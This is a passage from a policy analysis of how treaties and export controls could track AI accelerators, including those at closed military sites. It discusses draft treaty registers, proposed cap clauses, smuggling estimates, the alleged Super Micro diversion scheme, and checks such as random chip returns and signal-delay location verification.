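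That reply is weaker for computers than for missiles. An observer 50 yards from a missile in a canister can learn little about it, but a nearby receiver might pick up the electromagnetic signals that computers emit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that blocking such signals may require a large metal enclosure. Inspectors at a gate would also learn about shift patterns, visitors and deliveries, none of which a rival needs to know to count chips.

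A military might also want to stop the checks in a crisis. According to Mauricio Baker, START let either side suspend nearly the whole inspection system while it dispersed its missiles for safety. After a similar suspension for chips, inspectors could recount the accelerators at inspected sites to see how many had left, but they would have missed any that went straight from a factory to the military.

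The lists of identifiers would also tell a rival which models and production batches a closed site depends on, and the rival could look for flaws in those batches or interfere with the supply of spares. Keeping the lists secret at the gate would achieve little if the rival could read the registry, because it could identify the transferred accelerators by seeing which ones disappeared. An international inspectorate could hold the identifiers and give governments only the totals. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari found such institutional inspectors in 47.4% of the multilateral cases in their treaty database and 4.9% of the bilateral ones. The IAEA reported in 1998 that nobody had substantiated a leak of its confidential safeguards information.

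*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that a good record is not enough, and that the inspected side should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. The state could partly address this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each list, a short code computed from the list and a secret random number. The code does not reveal the identifiers, but it would no longer match the list if anyone changed one. In a dispute, the state could show the list to an agreed panel, which could confirm that it was the original. Delivery dates and totals would still show how fast a military was expanding, though reporting monthly, as the INF inspectors did, would obscure this a little.

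Tampering is probably the most serious of these objections. A military will hesitate to plug in a computer that a rival's inspectors have handled, because a device the size of a grain of rice could be enough to compromise it. The missile treaties offer a good rule, that the host does the handling. Under START, an escort removed the covers and chose where the monitors could measure, and the host supplied the weight sensors. With accelerators, the host's technicians could connect the cables, and the inspector would only run the key test. Inspectors would need to touch the machine only to attach a seal to the outside, and the host could examine the seal first and remove it after delivery.

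Accelerators coming out pose the opposite risk, because they could carry secrets with them. Their main memory loses its contents without power, but the boards also have small permanent memories for firmware. Security officers often prefer to destroy anything that has held classified data. The state could remove the storage drives, let inspectors confirm the processors' identities and then shred everything while the inspectors watch. That would satisfy a rival at least as well as returning the accelerators to civilian use.

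### A transfer depot away from the base

Most of these objections weaken if the checks happen somewhere else. The state could set up a depot, perhaps a warehouse near a civilian airport, and send every accelerator bound for a closed site through it. Inspectors would check the seals and identifiers there and sign the receipt. Military drivers would then take the racks away, and nobody would follow them. Anything coming out of a closed site would return through the same building, which would need enough power and cooling to test a rack or two at a time.

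The inspectors would never learn where the bases were or see who visited them. After collecting the machines, the military could take as long as it wanted to dismantle them and look for implants, since the count would already be complete. A depot would also need far fewer inspectors. If a state had 12 closed sites, stationing 30 inspectors at each would require 360 people. Their pay would total $29 million to $47 million a year, based on the $80,000 to $130,000 that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for an international inspector. Pay for 30 inspectors at one depot would be a twelfth of that.

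In exchange, the rival would give up watching the gates of the closed sites. Watching gates was never very useful for tracking small, portable items, so the depot looks like the better choice, except perhaps for a new hall that inspectors have seen empty. The rival would also have to treat everything that leaves the depot as one national stock, because it could not tell which base had received what.

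Inspectors at the depot would miss any accelerators that a manufacturer delivered straight to a base. The agreement would have to require that new purchases for closed sites also pass through the depot, and inspectors would need production figures to check compliance. Mauricio Baker suggests portal monitoring at chip factories. A chip factory resembles the Votkinsk missile plant more than a data centre does, because a chip has to leave the factory before anyone can use it.

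Inspectors could also use the depot to check on accelerators that had already passed through it. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, in which a buyer must send back chosen chips at short notice. Suppose a state had declared 10,000 accelerators in its closed sites but had secretly passed 1,000 of them to an ally. If inspectors asked for 50 at random, the chance that at least one was missing would be 99.5%. If the notice was too long, though, the ally might send the requested chips back in time. Inspectors could not use the requests to find accelerators that had bypassed the depot, because they can ask only for identifiers they already have.

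## Chip accounts in proposed AI agreements

Inspectors can ask for a particular chip only if someone has already listed it. Researchers have proposed such lists since 2023. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, went furthest in turning them into treaty language. Their draft, published in November 2025, would ban training runs, the computations that produce or modify an AI model, above a certain size. Its chip accounts are meant to make that ban enforceable. A technical body would receive the accounts, and an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would oversee it.

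### The register in Articles V and VI

Under Article V, each state has 120 days after the agreement enters into force to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and submit a register. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity and interconnections, with serial numbers "where available". The state must update it at least every 90 days.

A cluster also counts if its accelerators have more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This partly solves the problem with Nvidia's H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has plenty of memory. It would take about 107 H20s to exceed the arithmetic limit, but only 14, at 96 GB each, to exceed the memory limit.

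A register that may be three months old is little help in tracking chips, so the draft also requires a state to give 14 days' notice of any transfer, within the country or abroad. To move 10,000 accelerators on 1 June, the state would have to notify the technical body by 18 May. The technical body must also approve the transfer first, which the nuclear export rules do not require. Inspectors may watch the move, and the technical body may ask for chain-of-custody records. In an emergency, the state can move the chips first and report as soon as practicable.

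Under the draft, broken and surplus chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Suppose 500 of a data centre's 10,000 accelerators fail each year. After two years only 9,000 work, but the register still shows 10,000 unless inspectors have overseen the destruction of the 1,000 failed chips. An overcount is safer for a rival than an undercount, and the owner has a reason to correct it. The draft also forbids owners to salvage or resell parts without permission, to stop anyone from quietly rebuilding working machines from the scrap.

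Clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer stay off the register. Scher and colleagues considered registering every loose chip and every sale but decided against it, because they expect few such chips to be unaccounted for once states have listed the larger clusters. Their decision is reasonable for a ban on large training runs but less reassuring to a rival trying to count all of a military's chips.

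Under Article VI, monitoring of new chips starts when factories make the processors and their high-bandwidth memory, and continues through testing, packaging, assembly and sale until the chips are installed in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Selling chip-making equipment requires the consent of the whole Council, even between members, because a factory could keep producing chips for years after its owner's government left the agreement.

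For a closed military site, Article VI is probably more useful than Article V. If a defence ministry bought 10,000 accelerators directly from the maker, the chips would be on record before the ministry took delivery. The rule on unmonitored factories would also cover Chinese chipmakers, whose output would be missed by accounting at TSMC alone. Someone would still have to find any factory a state kept secret.

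### Sensitive facilities under Article VII

Under Article VII, which covers how the chips are used, states accept continuous checks at their declared clusters. These may involve resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, or rerunning some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If the technical body cannot tell whether chips are being used for something prohibited, the operator must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

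The fifth paragraph allows methods to vary between facilities, depending on how likely each is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated equipment, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. In their notes, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but write that it would "still be necessary to verify" that their data centres were not being used for dangerous AI work. They also concede that unequal treatment could weaken support for the agreement if states thought it unfair.

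This paragraph changes only how inspectors check the use of chips. The register in Article V contains no such allowance, so a military would still have to report where its clusters were and how many chips they had. It would also have to switch off unverifiable chips.

Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States could presumably block an order to switch off a Pentagon data centre, and China could block approval of a transfer into it, despite the draft's presumption that transfers between members go ahead. Few militaries would accept a rule that let their main rival refuse them computers.

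The draft does not exempt closed sites because a single large one could quickly break the agreement's central rule, which prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision format, would need two years to do that many. At the same rate, the 10,000 H100s in the hypothetical transfer would need about 28 hours.

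### Mauricio Baker's accounts and what changed

Many of these ideas appeared in 2023 in an appendix to Mauricio Baker's study of nuclear verification, which built on Yonadav Shavit's work on checking large training runs by monitoring chips. Baker called the scheme "not a policy suggestion" and meant it to show that inspectors could verify chip accounts mainly with methods that had already worked for nuclear arms control.

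Under this scheme, a state ensures that every leading AI chip has a unique identifier and reports its location and specifications to an international organisation. It also reports the machines that make the chips. The scheme allows data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. An inspector who finds one in an office basement doesn't need to work out what it was doing there, because its location alone breaks the rules.

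To check the list, inspectors choose identifiers at random, and the operator has to produce those chips. If one is missing, the operator could claim that it left for another site the day before. Baker therefore suggests requiring sites to hold each chip for a minimum period before sending it on. If the period were 30 days, every chip the site had received in the past 30 days would have to be there.

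Picking chips from a list to check does not reveal chips missing from the list. To find those, inspectors would count the chips in server rooms, search rooms that supposedly have none, and watch the exits to stop anyone carrying chips out during the visit. At chip factories, they could install instruments on the production machines, track purchases of materials and monitor the gates. They would also watch the destruction of old chips. A state could instead store them until they were obsolete, which might suit a military that did not want to hand over boards that had held secrets.

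Baker counted at least five layers of defence against a serious attempt to use many chips at undeclared locations. A military exclusion would end searches for extra chips and random on-the-spot requests at the closed site. Inspectors could still check chips at factories, in transit and at destruction sites.

Later work changed the scheme in several ways. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued for relying mainly on tracking chips through the supply chain. They were less hopeful about detecting secret data centres, partly because developers were learning to spread a training run across many small data centres instead of using one large one.

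*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and four co-authors, 2025) shifts the emphasis from where chips are to what they do. States would account for all large-scale use of AI chips, meaning thousands of chips for several months. They could declare whole clusters instead of registering individual chips, though the paper notes that listing chips makes verification easier. It proposes six largely independent layers of evidence. Three are technical (security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters), and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence).

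The paper also points out that verification is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheating state will cheat where it is least likely to be caught. If a military exclusion had no size limit, the excluded inventory would be the obvious place. The three layers that depend on people could in principle still reach a closed site, but a defence ministry is very unlikely to let foreign inspectors interview its staff about classified work.

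The November 2025 draft then supplied what these papers lacked, deadlines and legal duties.

### Who reports, and when a record closes

Two other proposals rely on the companies that make and sell chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), manufacturers and suppliers would report to an international registry, and inspectors would compare the entries with factory logs, customs papers and data from large buyers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would begin with a registry of transfers and later add chain-of-custody rules and random audits.

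| Proposal | Who reports | What the record contains | What changes or closes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baker | States | Location, specifications and identifier of each chip | Regular updates, then inspected destruction |
| Scher and Thiergart | Owners and operators | Chips and their locations | Sales |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Chip makers, factories and suppliers | Production volumes, specifications and sales | New production and sales reports |
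| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Producers, sellers and resellers | Transfers, possibly with an identifier for each chip | Each further transfer |
| Scher and colleagues | States | Location, type and quantity, with identifiers where available | Updates every 90 days, then a destruction certificate |

In their 2026 survey of eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten found a registry of chip locations in seven and production tracking in six. In the regime they consider sufficient for new chips, inspectors follow each one from the factory to its installation in a monitored facility, and then the facility's own monitoring takes over. Inspectors would lose track of a chip bound for a closed site between those two stages.

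An agreement would do best to collect reports from both chip manufacturers and owners and compare them. A manufacturer knows what it shipped and to whom, and usually gains little by hiding a sale to a foreign army, but it may not know that the buyer resold the chips. The owner knows where the chips are now but has more reason to hide them. If manufacturers reported selling a defence ministry 14,000 accelerators and the ministry declared 12,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 2,000.

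A registry should keep a chip's record open after the chip is transferred to the military, and replace its address with "excluded inventory". Closing the record at transfer would remove the chip from the accounts just when a rival began to worry about it. The entry should change only after the chip's verified return, and the record should close only after its verified destruction.

### Three positions on military accelerators

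Some researchers do not assume that agreements will exempt military computing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that future treaties might have to impose detailed rules on even very sensitive uses of AI. They call this assumption pessimistic and adopt it to test whether their methods would work under difficult conditions, not to recommend such treaties. Baker's accounts also make no exception for the military, and the 2025 paper that followed lists limits on military AI models among the rules that states might want to verify.

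Harack and colleagues suggest that states install special-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and build a shared one that both sides have checked and trust. The shared data centre could test whether a computation had followed the rules without revealing its contents. If militaries trusted this equipment, they would have much less need for an exclusion. But Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today and would need about five years of serious work before they could. The equipment would therefore come too late for an agreement signed next year.

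Scher and colleagues favor lighter inspection of sensitive sites. Inspectors would still learn how the chips were being used, but the proposal's weakness is that it leaves the hardest details to the technical body, such as how much access is enough and whether a camera may face a rack of classified computers.

The third position is to keep inspectors out of military sites but require the state to declare how many accelerators are in them. None of the proposals compared here develops it. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables also have no row for a military exclusion, but the tables are meant to cover only technical measures, not sovereignty.

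Researchers may have neglected the third position because it fits badly with a ban on large training runs. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 32 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in a year, so any military stock worth declaring would be far too large to be compatible with such a ban. The position makes more sense with a higher limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would prohibit training only above 10^27 operations. At the same speed, 32,000 H100s would need a year to reach that limit, and a military with 10,000 would need just over three years.

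The third position would also suit an agreement that limited the growth of each side's computing without trying to police individual training runs, because a rival would then mainly want to know the size of the closed stock. It is weaker than the other two, since it provides no evidence about how the chips are used, but it may be the only one that a major military would accept at first.

### Clauses for a declared exclusion

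An agreement that took the third position would need clauses along these lines. The numbers are illustrative.

1. A state notifies the inspectorate at least 14 days before any accelerator enters or leaves its excluded inventory. This applies to purchases, shipments and changes of owner, operator, network or security classification. Inspectors may count and test the accelerators before they enter, but may not block the move.
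2. The notice gives the model and identifier of each accelerator. Within 120 days of joining, the state submits the same information for the accelerators already in its excluded inventory. The inspectorate keeps the identifiers confidential and gives other states only the totals.
3. The excluded inventory may not exceed 40,000 accelerators or 60,000 H100-equivalents. An accelerator counts towards both limits from the day it leaves an inspected site or factory.
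4. The state brings each accelerator to an inspected place within six years of its entry. Inspectors subtract it from the total only after confirming its identity.
5. If the state wants to scrap an accelerator, inspectors witness the destruction and certify it by identifier. A broken accelerator counts as working until then. A lost one stays in the total for ten years.

The first clause uses the deadline from the November 2025 draft but does not require inspectors' approval, so a rival could not use the procedure to keep a military from getting computers. The list of changes covers cases like the Venado supercomputer, which was taken out of unclassified use but stayed at Los Alamos. A depot away from the base would be a convenient place for the tests.

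The cap needs two limits because chips improve. If a military replaced 40,000 H100s with the same number of B200s, its arithmetic capacity would rise to about 91,000 H100-equivalents. Even a fixed capacity becomes more useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, 60,000 H100-equivalents could do what would have taken 1.6 million at the start. Negotiators would have to review the cap often, and lowering it would be politically difficult.

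The opening list in the second clause is the weakest part because inspectors could not check it inside the closed sites. A state might even exaggerate its holdings if negotiators based each cap on them. A state with 10,000 military accelerators could claim 40,000 and gain room to add 30,000 more. Requiring identifiers makes this harder, since the state would need 30,000 real identifiers that did not already appear on someone else's list.

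A state that left chips off its list could never openly sell them, return them to the maker for repair or present them for destruction, because their identifiers would reveal the omission. A defector's photograph of an unlisted serial number would be evidence of a violation if the maker confirmed that the chip was genuine. If the list had no identifiers, a photograph of an accelerator could not show that it was undeclared. The clauses would not find hidden chips by themselves, and a state that was content to run them until they failed might never have to show them to anyone.

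The fourth clause would provide the first physical check on the declared figures, but not for several years. The military might want to keep some machines longer, and inspectors could allow this as long as those machines stayed in the total. The ten-year rule on losses is for equipment such as the containerised units that the Pentagon wants to use in the field. If one sank with a ship, nobody could witness its destruction. Leaving its accelerators in the total would use up part of the military's allowance, but would stop the military from claiming to have lost 5,000 that it had moved elsewhere. After ten years, the accelerators would probably matter very little.

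### Would a state disclose its military total?

Baker argues that governments have disclosed more sensitive information before. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their civil nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. Under some treaties, they also reported the number and type of the weapons that the treaty limited. New START let inspectors count the warheads on a missile. The host opened the missile's front end but put a soft cover over the contents, so inspectors could count the objects without seeing their design.

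The 2025 paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that declaring which chips a state owns is less sensitive than declaring how it uses them. A declaration of use could expose the state's models and algorithms. An enemy might use a declaration of ownership to choose targets, but the two superpowers accepted the same risk with their missile bases. Declaring only the total number of chips reveals even less, because the total contains no addresses.

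The nuclear stock figures that Britain and the United States published in the 1990s are a closer precedent for disclosing a total. But both countries had been producing for decades and were no longer racing to expand, so their figures mostly reflected past production. Military stocks of accelerators are growing fast, and disclosing a total would show a rival how quickly a new capability was arriving.

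The missile comparison has limits too. The first treaties relied on satellites to count missiles, so each side already had a fair idea of what the other would declare. Accelerators stay indoors, so declaring them would give the other side new information. The arms treaties also mostly limited deployed weapons, those ready for launch. Baker gives the example of a warhead in a warehouse, which would not count. The total in the clauses above would include accelerators still in their boxes, so in that respect the parties would have to disclose more than the superpowers did.

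Baker also notes that leaders accepted nuclear verification after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, while some of the risks from AI were still speculative when the study appeared in 2023. States can also stop disclosing, as Russia did when it suspended its participation in New START during its invasion of Ukraine. A party to an AI agreement could likewise stop reporting its military chips when the other side most wanted the figures.

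Secrecy has disadvantages for the state that keeps it. Suppose a military has 12,000 accelerators under a cap of 40,000 and will not disclose the number. A cautious rival will plan for 40,000 and may buy more accelerators. Disclosing the 12,000 could save both sides money if the rival believed it. A military might still prefer secrecy, either to look stronger than it is or, if it is far ahead, to avoid alarming others.

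The governments could compromise by giving the exact total to an international inspectorate and publishing only the cap, or a figure rounded to the nearest 10,000. Declared transfers would need the same treatment, since a rival that saw every shipment could work out much of the total. For a first agreement, this compromise seems more realistic than a public total. The strongest nuclear verification systems all replaced weaker ones, as Baker points out, and IAEA inspection began with research reactors before it covered a state's whole nuclear industry. Until the inspectorate could release the exact figure, other states would have to use the cap as their estimate.

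## What tracking exported AI chips has shown

The registries in these proposals have not been built. The closest thing to a working test of chip tracking is the set of export rules the United States has used since 2022 to try to control where its most advanced AI chips end up. Tracking these chips is hard because American officials have to follow them through private companies in other countries, and smugglers have strong reasons to hide them. Export officials also have a narrower aim than a party to an AI agreement would. They want to know whether particular chips have gone to China, while the party would want to know how many chips a rival's closed site holds, wherever they came from.

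### From the chip designer to the data centre

Nvidia sells some of its chips directly to the companies that will run them, and others to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, which assemble them into computers. Avellar and Grunewald, who reviewed ways of checking exported chips in September 2026, also describe the role of distributors and resellers. A few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to the final user. They supply resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world. A chip can therefore have three owners between Nvidia and the data centre that uses it.

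Each seller knows what it shipped and to whom, but nobody is required to combine the records. Nvidia can list every chip by its cryptographic key, and a server builder should know which chips went into which machine, but a reseller's invoice may give only a model and a quantity. By that stage, private companies abroad hold most of the records, and American officials need foreign governments' help to see them. If the last buyer is a military, outsiders may be able to trace the chips only as far as the reseller.

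The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces the export rules, holds licence applications and export filings, which give quantities and end users. These show how much has been shipped over time, but not what is at an address today. If the filings show that a firm in Malaysia has received 2,000 accelerators since 2024, BIS can't tell from them whether the firm still has 2,000 or only 200. The ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. However, data centres that BIS has approved in advance, called validated end users, must keep such logs and report twice a year, which is close to what a nuclear plant does.

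Sellers have limited legal reasons to look further down the chain. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for chips that a distributor or reseller sells on, unless they knew that it meant to divert them. A suspicious order obliges them to ask questions, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out the answers. Foreign resellers are liable under US law too, but prosecutors have to find and extradite them. Factories outside the United States also make most of the chips that American companies sell abroad. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says this makes it much harder for US law enforcement to notice or stop a diversion. His remarks appear in an interview by Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

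### Estimates of smuggling to China

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. That number is about 2% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide, and 45 times the hypothetical transfer of 10,000 chips.

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, and adding up the chips in those schemes gives a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have built statistical models from these reports to estimate the total, including chips from undiscovered schemes.

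Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips depend heavily on how much smuggling remains hidden. For example, if the known schemes moved 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 with 50% of smuggling hidden and 500,000 with 90% hidden. Feldgoise uses the same two percentages to explain why the estimates are so uncertain.

The ranges are therefore wide. In 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The figure of 450,000 for two years presumably rests on similar evidence, so it seems safest to read it as "probably hundreds of thousands". A rival trying to set an upper limit would have to use the top of such a range, because the modellers themselves give the true number an even chance of exceeding the median. It would also have to guess how many of the chips had gone to the military.

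### The Super Micro case

One alleged scheme could account for a noticeable part of that total. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member of a server manufacturer, Ruei-Tsang Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the three were associated with the company and that it was not a defendant.

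In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, and that the defendants helped prepare false records to support this. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Southeast Asia. There, a logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

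According to prosecutors, the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of them allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. If accelerators made up three quarters of the price and cost $31,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025, the company would have bought about 60,000 accelerators, and about 12,000 would have gone to China that spring. The true numbers may be lower, since some of the servers contained newer and more expensive chips. Even so, smugglers would have moved about as many accelerators in a few weeks as the hypothetical military transfer involves.

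Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the machines that were supposed to be in the buyer's warehouses. The replicas stood in for the real servers when the manufacturer audited a warehouse in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the replicas again. A surveillance camera recorded them using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates this to December 2025 and reports that Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer. According to Avellar and Grunewald's reading of the indictment, one defendant also posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

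Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts covering export violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstruction of justice. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. His trial was due in November, but the court moved it to March 2027, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*.

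On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used his companies as a front for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, and for customers in China. It quotes the US attorney as saying some of these customers had ties to the Chinese military. Shao and Chang are fugitives. No court has yet tested the allegations against Liaw, Chang and Shao, and Megaspeed has said its business is lawful.

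If the allegations are true, the case is a large real example of a problem that had been mostly hypothetical. An inspector with a perfect registry could have read the stickers in that warehouse and found every serial number where it belonged. A state could hide an undeclared transfer the same way, by leaving replicas in a civilian warehouse and sending the real machines to a closed army site.

Trying to switch on the replicas would have exposed them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether equipment works, look for signs that someone has moved the stickers, and compare the staff they meet with a list of names supplied in advance. They propose using serial numbers as a first screen and confirming a chip's identity with its cryptographic key. An agreement should therefore require any warehouse holding accelerators to have enough power to test a few. Otherwise, an owner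 could always say that the machines were in storage and couldn't be switched on.

The case also weakens the argument that sellers' records are a good check on buyers. A manufacturer may gain little from hiding a sale, but employees who earn money or status from big orders may have a reason to hide one. The alleged conspirators here included a co-founder of the manufacturer, and they allegedly deceived its compliance staff, among others.

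Screening customers before a sale did not stop the trade either, according to the new indictment. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports the indictment's allegations that the manufacturer stopped dealing with Megaspeed in early 2025 because of compliance concerns, and that Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. With eight accelerators per server, which is common, the order would include over 8,000 accelerators. A defence ministry could use front companies in the same way to buy accelerators outside its declared total.

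### Which checks would work at a closed site

Avellar and Grunewald chose methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could start using within about a year. They used their own judgement, rather than trials, to rate each method against several kinds of opponent, including well-funded, state-linked buyers. The last column of the table applies each method to a military site that admits no inspectors and has no connection to outside networks.

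| Check | Rated effectiveness for exports | Use at a closed, disconnected site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing documents | Low | Up to the gate only |
| On-site inspection | High | None |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | None |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | None, unless staff bring the chips out |
| Random return requests | High | Possible |
| Location from signal delay | High | None |

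To trace documents, an auditor follows a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers, transport logs and the receiving data centre's records, because following every chip would involve too many firms and countries. Avellar and Grunewald think the method would catch only opponents of low to moderate sophistication, since a better-organised one can forge papers or hide behind a chain of companies. A military could forge its own receipts more easily than any smuggler could. For a closed site, the papers that matter are therefore those from before the delivery, especially a foreign manufacturer's, but they don't show what happens to the chips afterwards.

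On-site inspectors compare a sample of serial numbers with the records and photograph what they find. This requires good records, though inspectors without them can still sometimes detect a violation, for instance if a company has supposedly received thousands of accelerators but its building could hold only a few hundred. Inspections are expensive, and BIS is short of money and modern equipment. The administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald say would not fully cover the shortfall. They would reserve site visits for high-risk exports. More money would not help at a closed site, because inspectors are not allowed in.

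Video is cheaper but easier to fake, since AI can now generate a convincing live picture of a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald suggest fixed cameras that sign their footage with a built-in cryptographic key, each in view of another camera so that tampering would be visible. In a video tour, a staff member carries the camera and follows unpredictable instructions from the auditor, such as to hold up a code or open a certain rack. Live video from a classified data hall would need an outside connection, which the hall's security officers would not allow. Staff could carry a few accelerators to an unclassified room and film them there, but once they are in that room, inspectors would do better to examine them directly.

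### Asking for chips back

Random return requests are the only method on the list that a closed site could accept without giving outsiders access to its buildings or network. In the export version, BIS would pick serial numbers from a central registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The deadline is short so that an owner has no time to bring a chip back from China. Staff would check whether each chip is a replica or has a swapped serial number, then return it.

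Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would not burden owners much, because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which found that about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. BIS could also lend owners a spare chip while it examined theirs.

The procedure would be more awkward for a military, which would need its own spares because it would be unlikely to install any from a rival's inspectors. Newer machines also make it hard to send back a single chip. In a rack like the Naval Postgraduate School's, removing one would probably mean sending a tray of four. Security staff would also have to make sure the tray held no secrets before it left. That might take longer than the 48-hour deadline, but extending the deadline would make cheating easier.

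Inspectors would also need to make more requests to detect small losses. With 10,000 declared accelerators, 50 random requests would almost certainly reveal a loss of 1,000, but would have only about a 39% chance of revealing a loss of 100. For a 95% chance, inspectors would need about 300 requests. If each request removed a tray of four, up to 1,200 accelerators, or 12% of the stock, would be temporarily out of use. The parties could spread the requests over a year, but a state that had moved chips abroad would then have longer to rearrange them.

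CSET is less keen on sending chips to an inspector, which it calls "mail-in inspections". Feldgoise and two colleagues judged five types of location check by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and signal delay passed all four tests, and mail-in inspections fell short at least on security. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge the risk of replicas and swapped serial numbers but still rate the method highly. Testing each returned chip's cryptographic key would detect most replicas, but it would not show where the chip had been the week before. That matters a lot to an export official and somewhat less to a rival who only wants to know that the state still has the chip.

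The Illinois failure rate would also help inspectors judge a claim that chips had burned out inside a closed site. At 0.45% a year, about 45 chips in a stock of 10,000 would fail annually, or about 225 over five years, so a claim that 2,000 had failed in that time would look very suspicious. The rate is too imprecise to settle a smaller dispute, because it is based on only about five failures a year among 1,056 chips, and a military's machines might fail at a different rate.

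### Inferring location from signal delay

The remaining method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with its key, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip with a round trip of 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km away. Replies to several landmarks narrow down the area. The estimate is usually too coarse to identify a building, but it can show that a chip sent to Singapore has not been moved to Beijing.

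Researchers have built a basic version of location verification for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. CSET's team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which physical inspections detected more diverted chips per dollar than location verification.

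An owner can make a chip seem farther from a landmark than it is by routing traffic the long way round. A private high-speed line can't beat the speed of light, but it can make a distant chip seem somewhat closer if the system allows for ordinary internet connections, which are much slower than that limit. Someone who gained control of a landmark server could falsify the times. Placing more landmarks near high-risk countries, and recording where each chip is supposed to be, would make all this harder.

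The method cannot work inside a disconnected site because the chip never receives the landmark server's message. It also fails for chips in transit or in a warehouse. A missing response does not show whether an accelerator is in a classified hall, in a crate, broken or being smuggled. It would be strange to ask any military to connect a classified network to a foreign landmark server just for this purpose.

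Signal delay could still help without access to the closed sites. If every accelerator in ordinary data centres had to respond once a week, inspectors could identify those that stopped. They could compare them with the declared transfers, look in the warehouses, and ask the owners about the rest. A state that moved 500 accelerators into a closed site without declaring them would have to explain why all 500 had stopped responding. This would only cover chips that had the software and were on the list, so it would probably miss older chips and those from Chinese manufacturers.

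### The Chip Security Act

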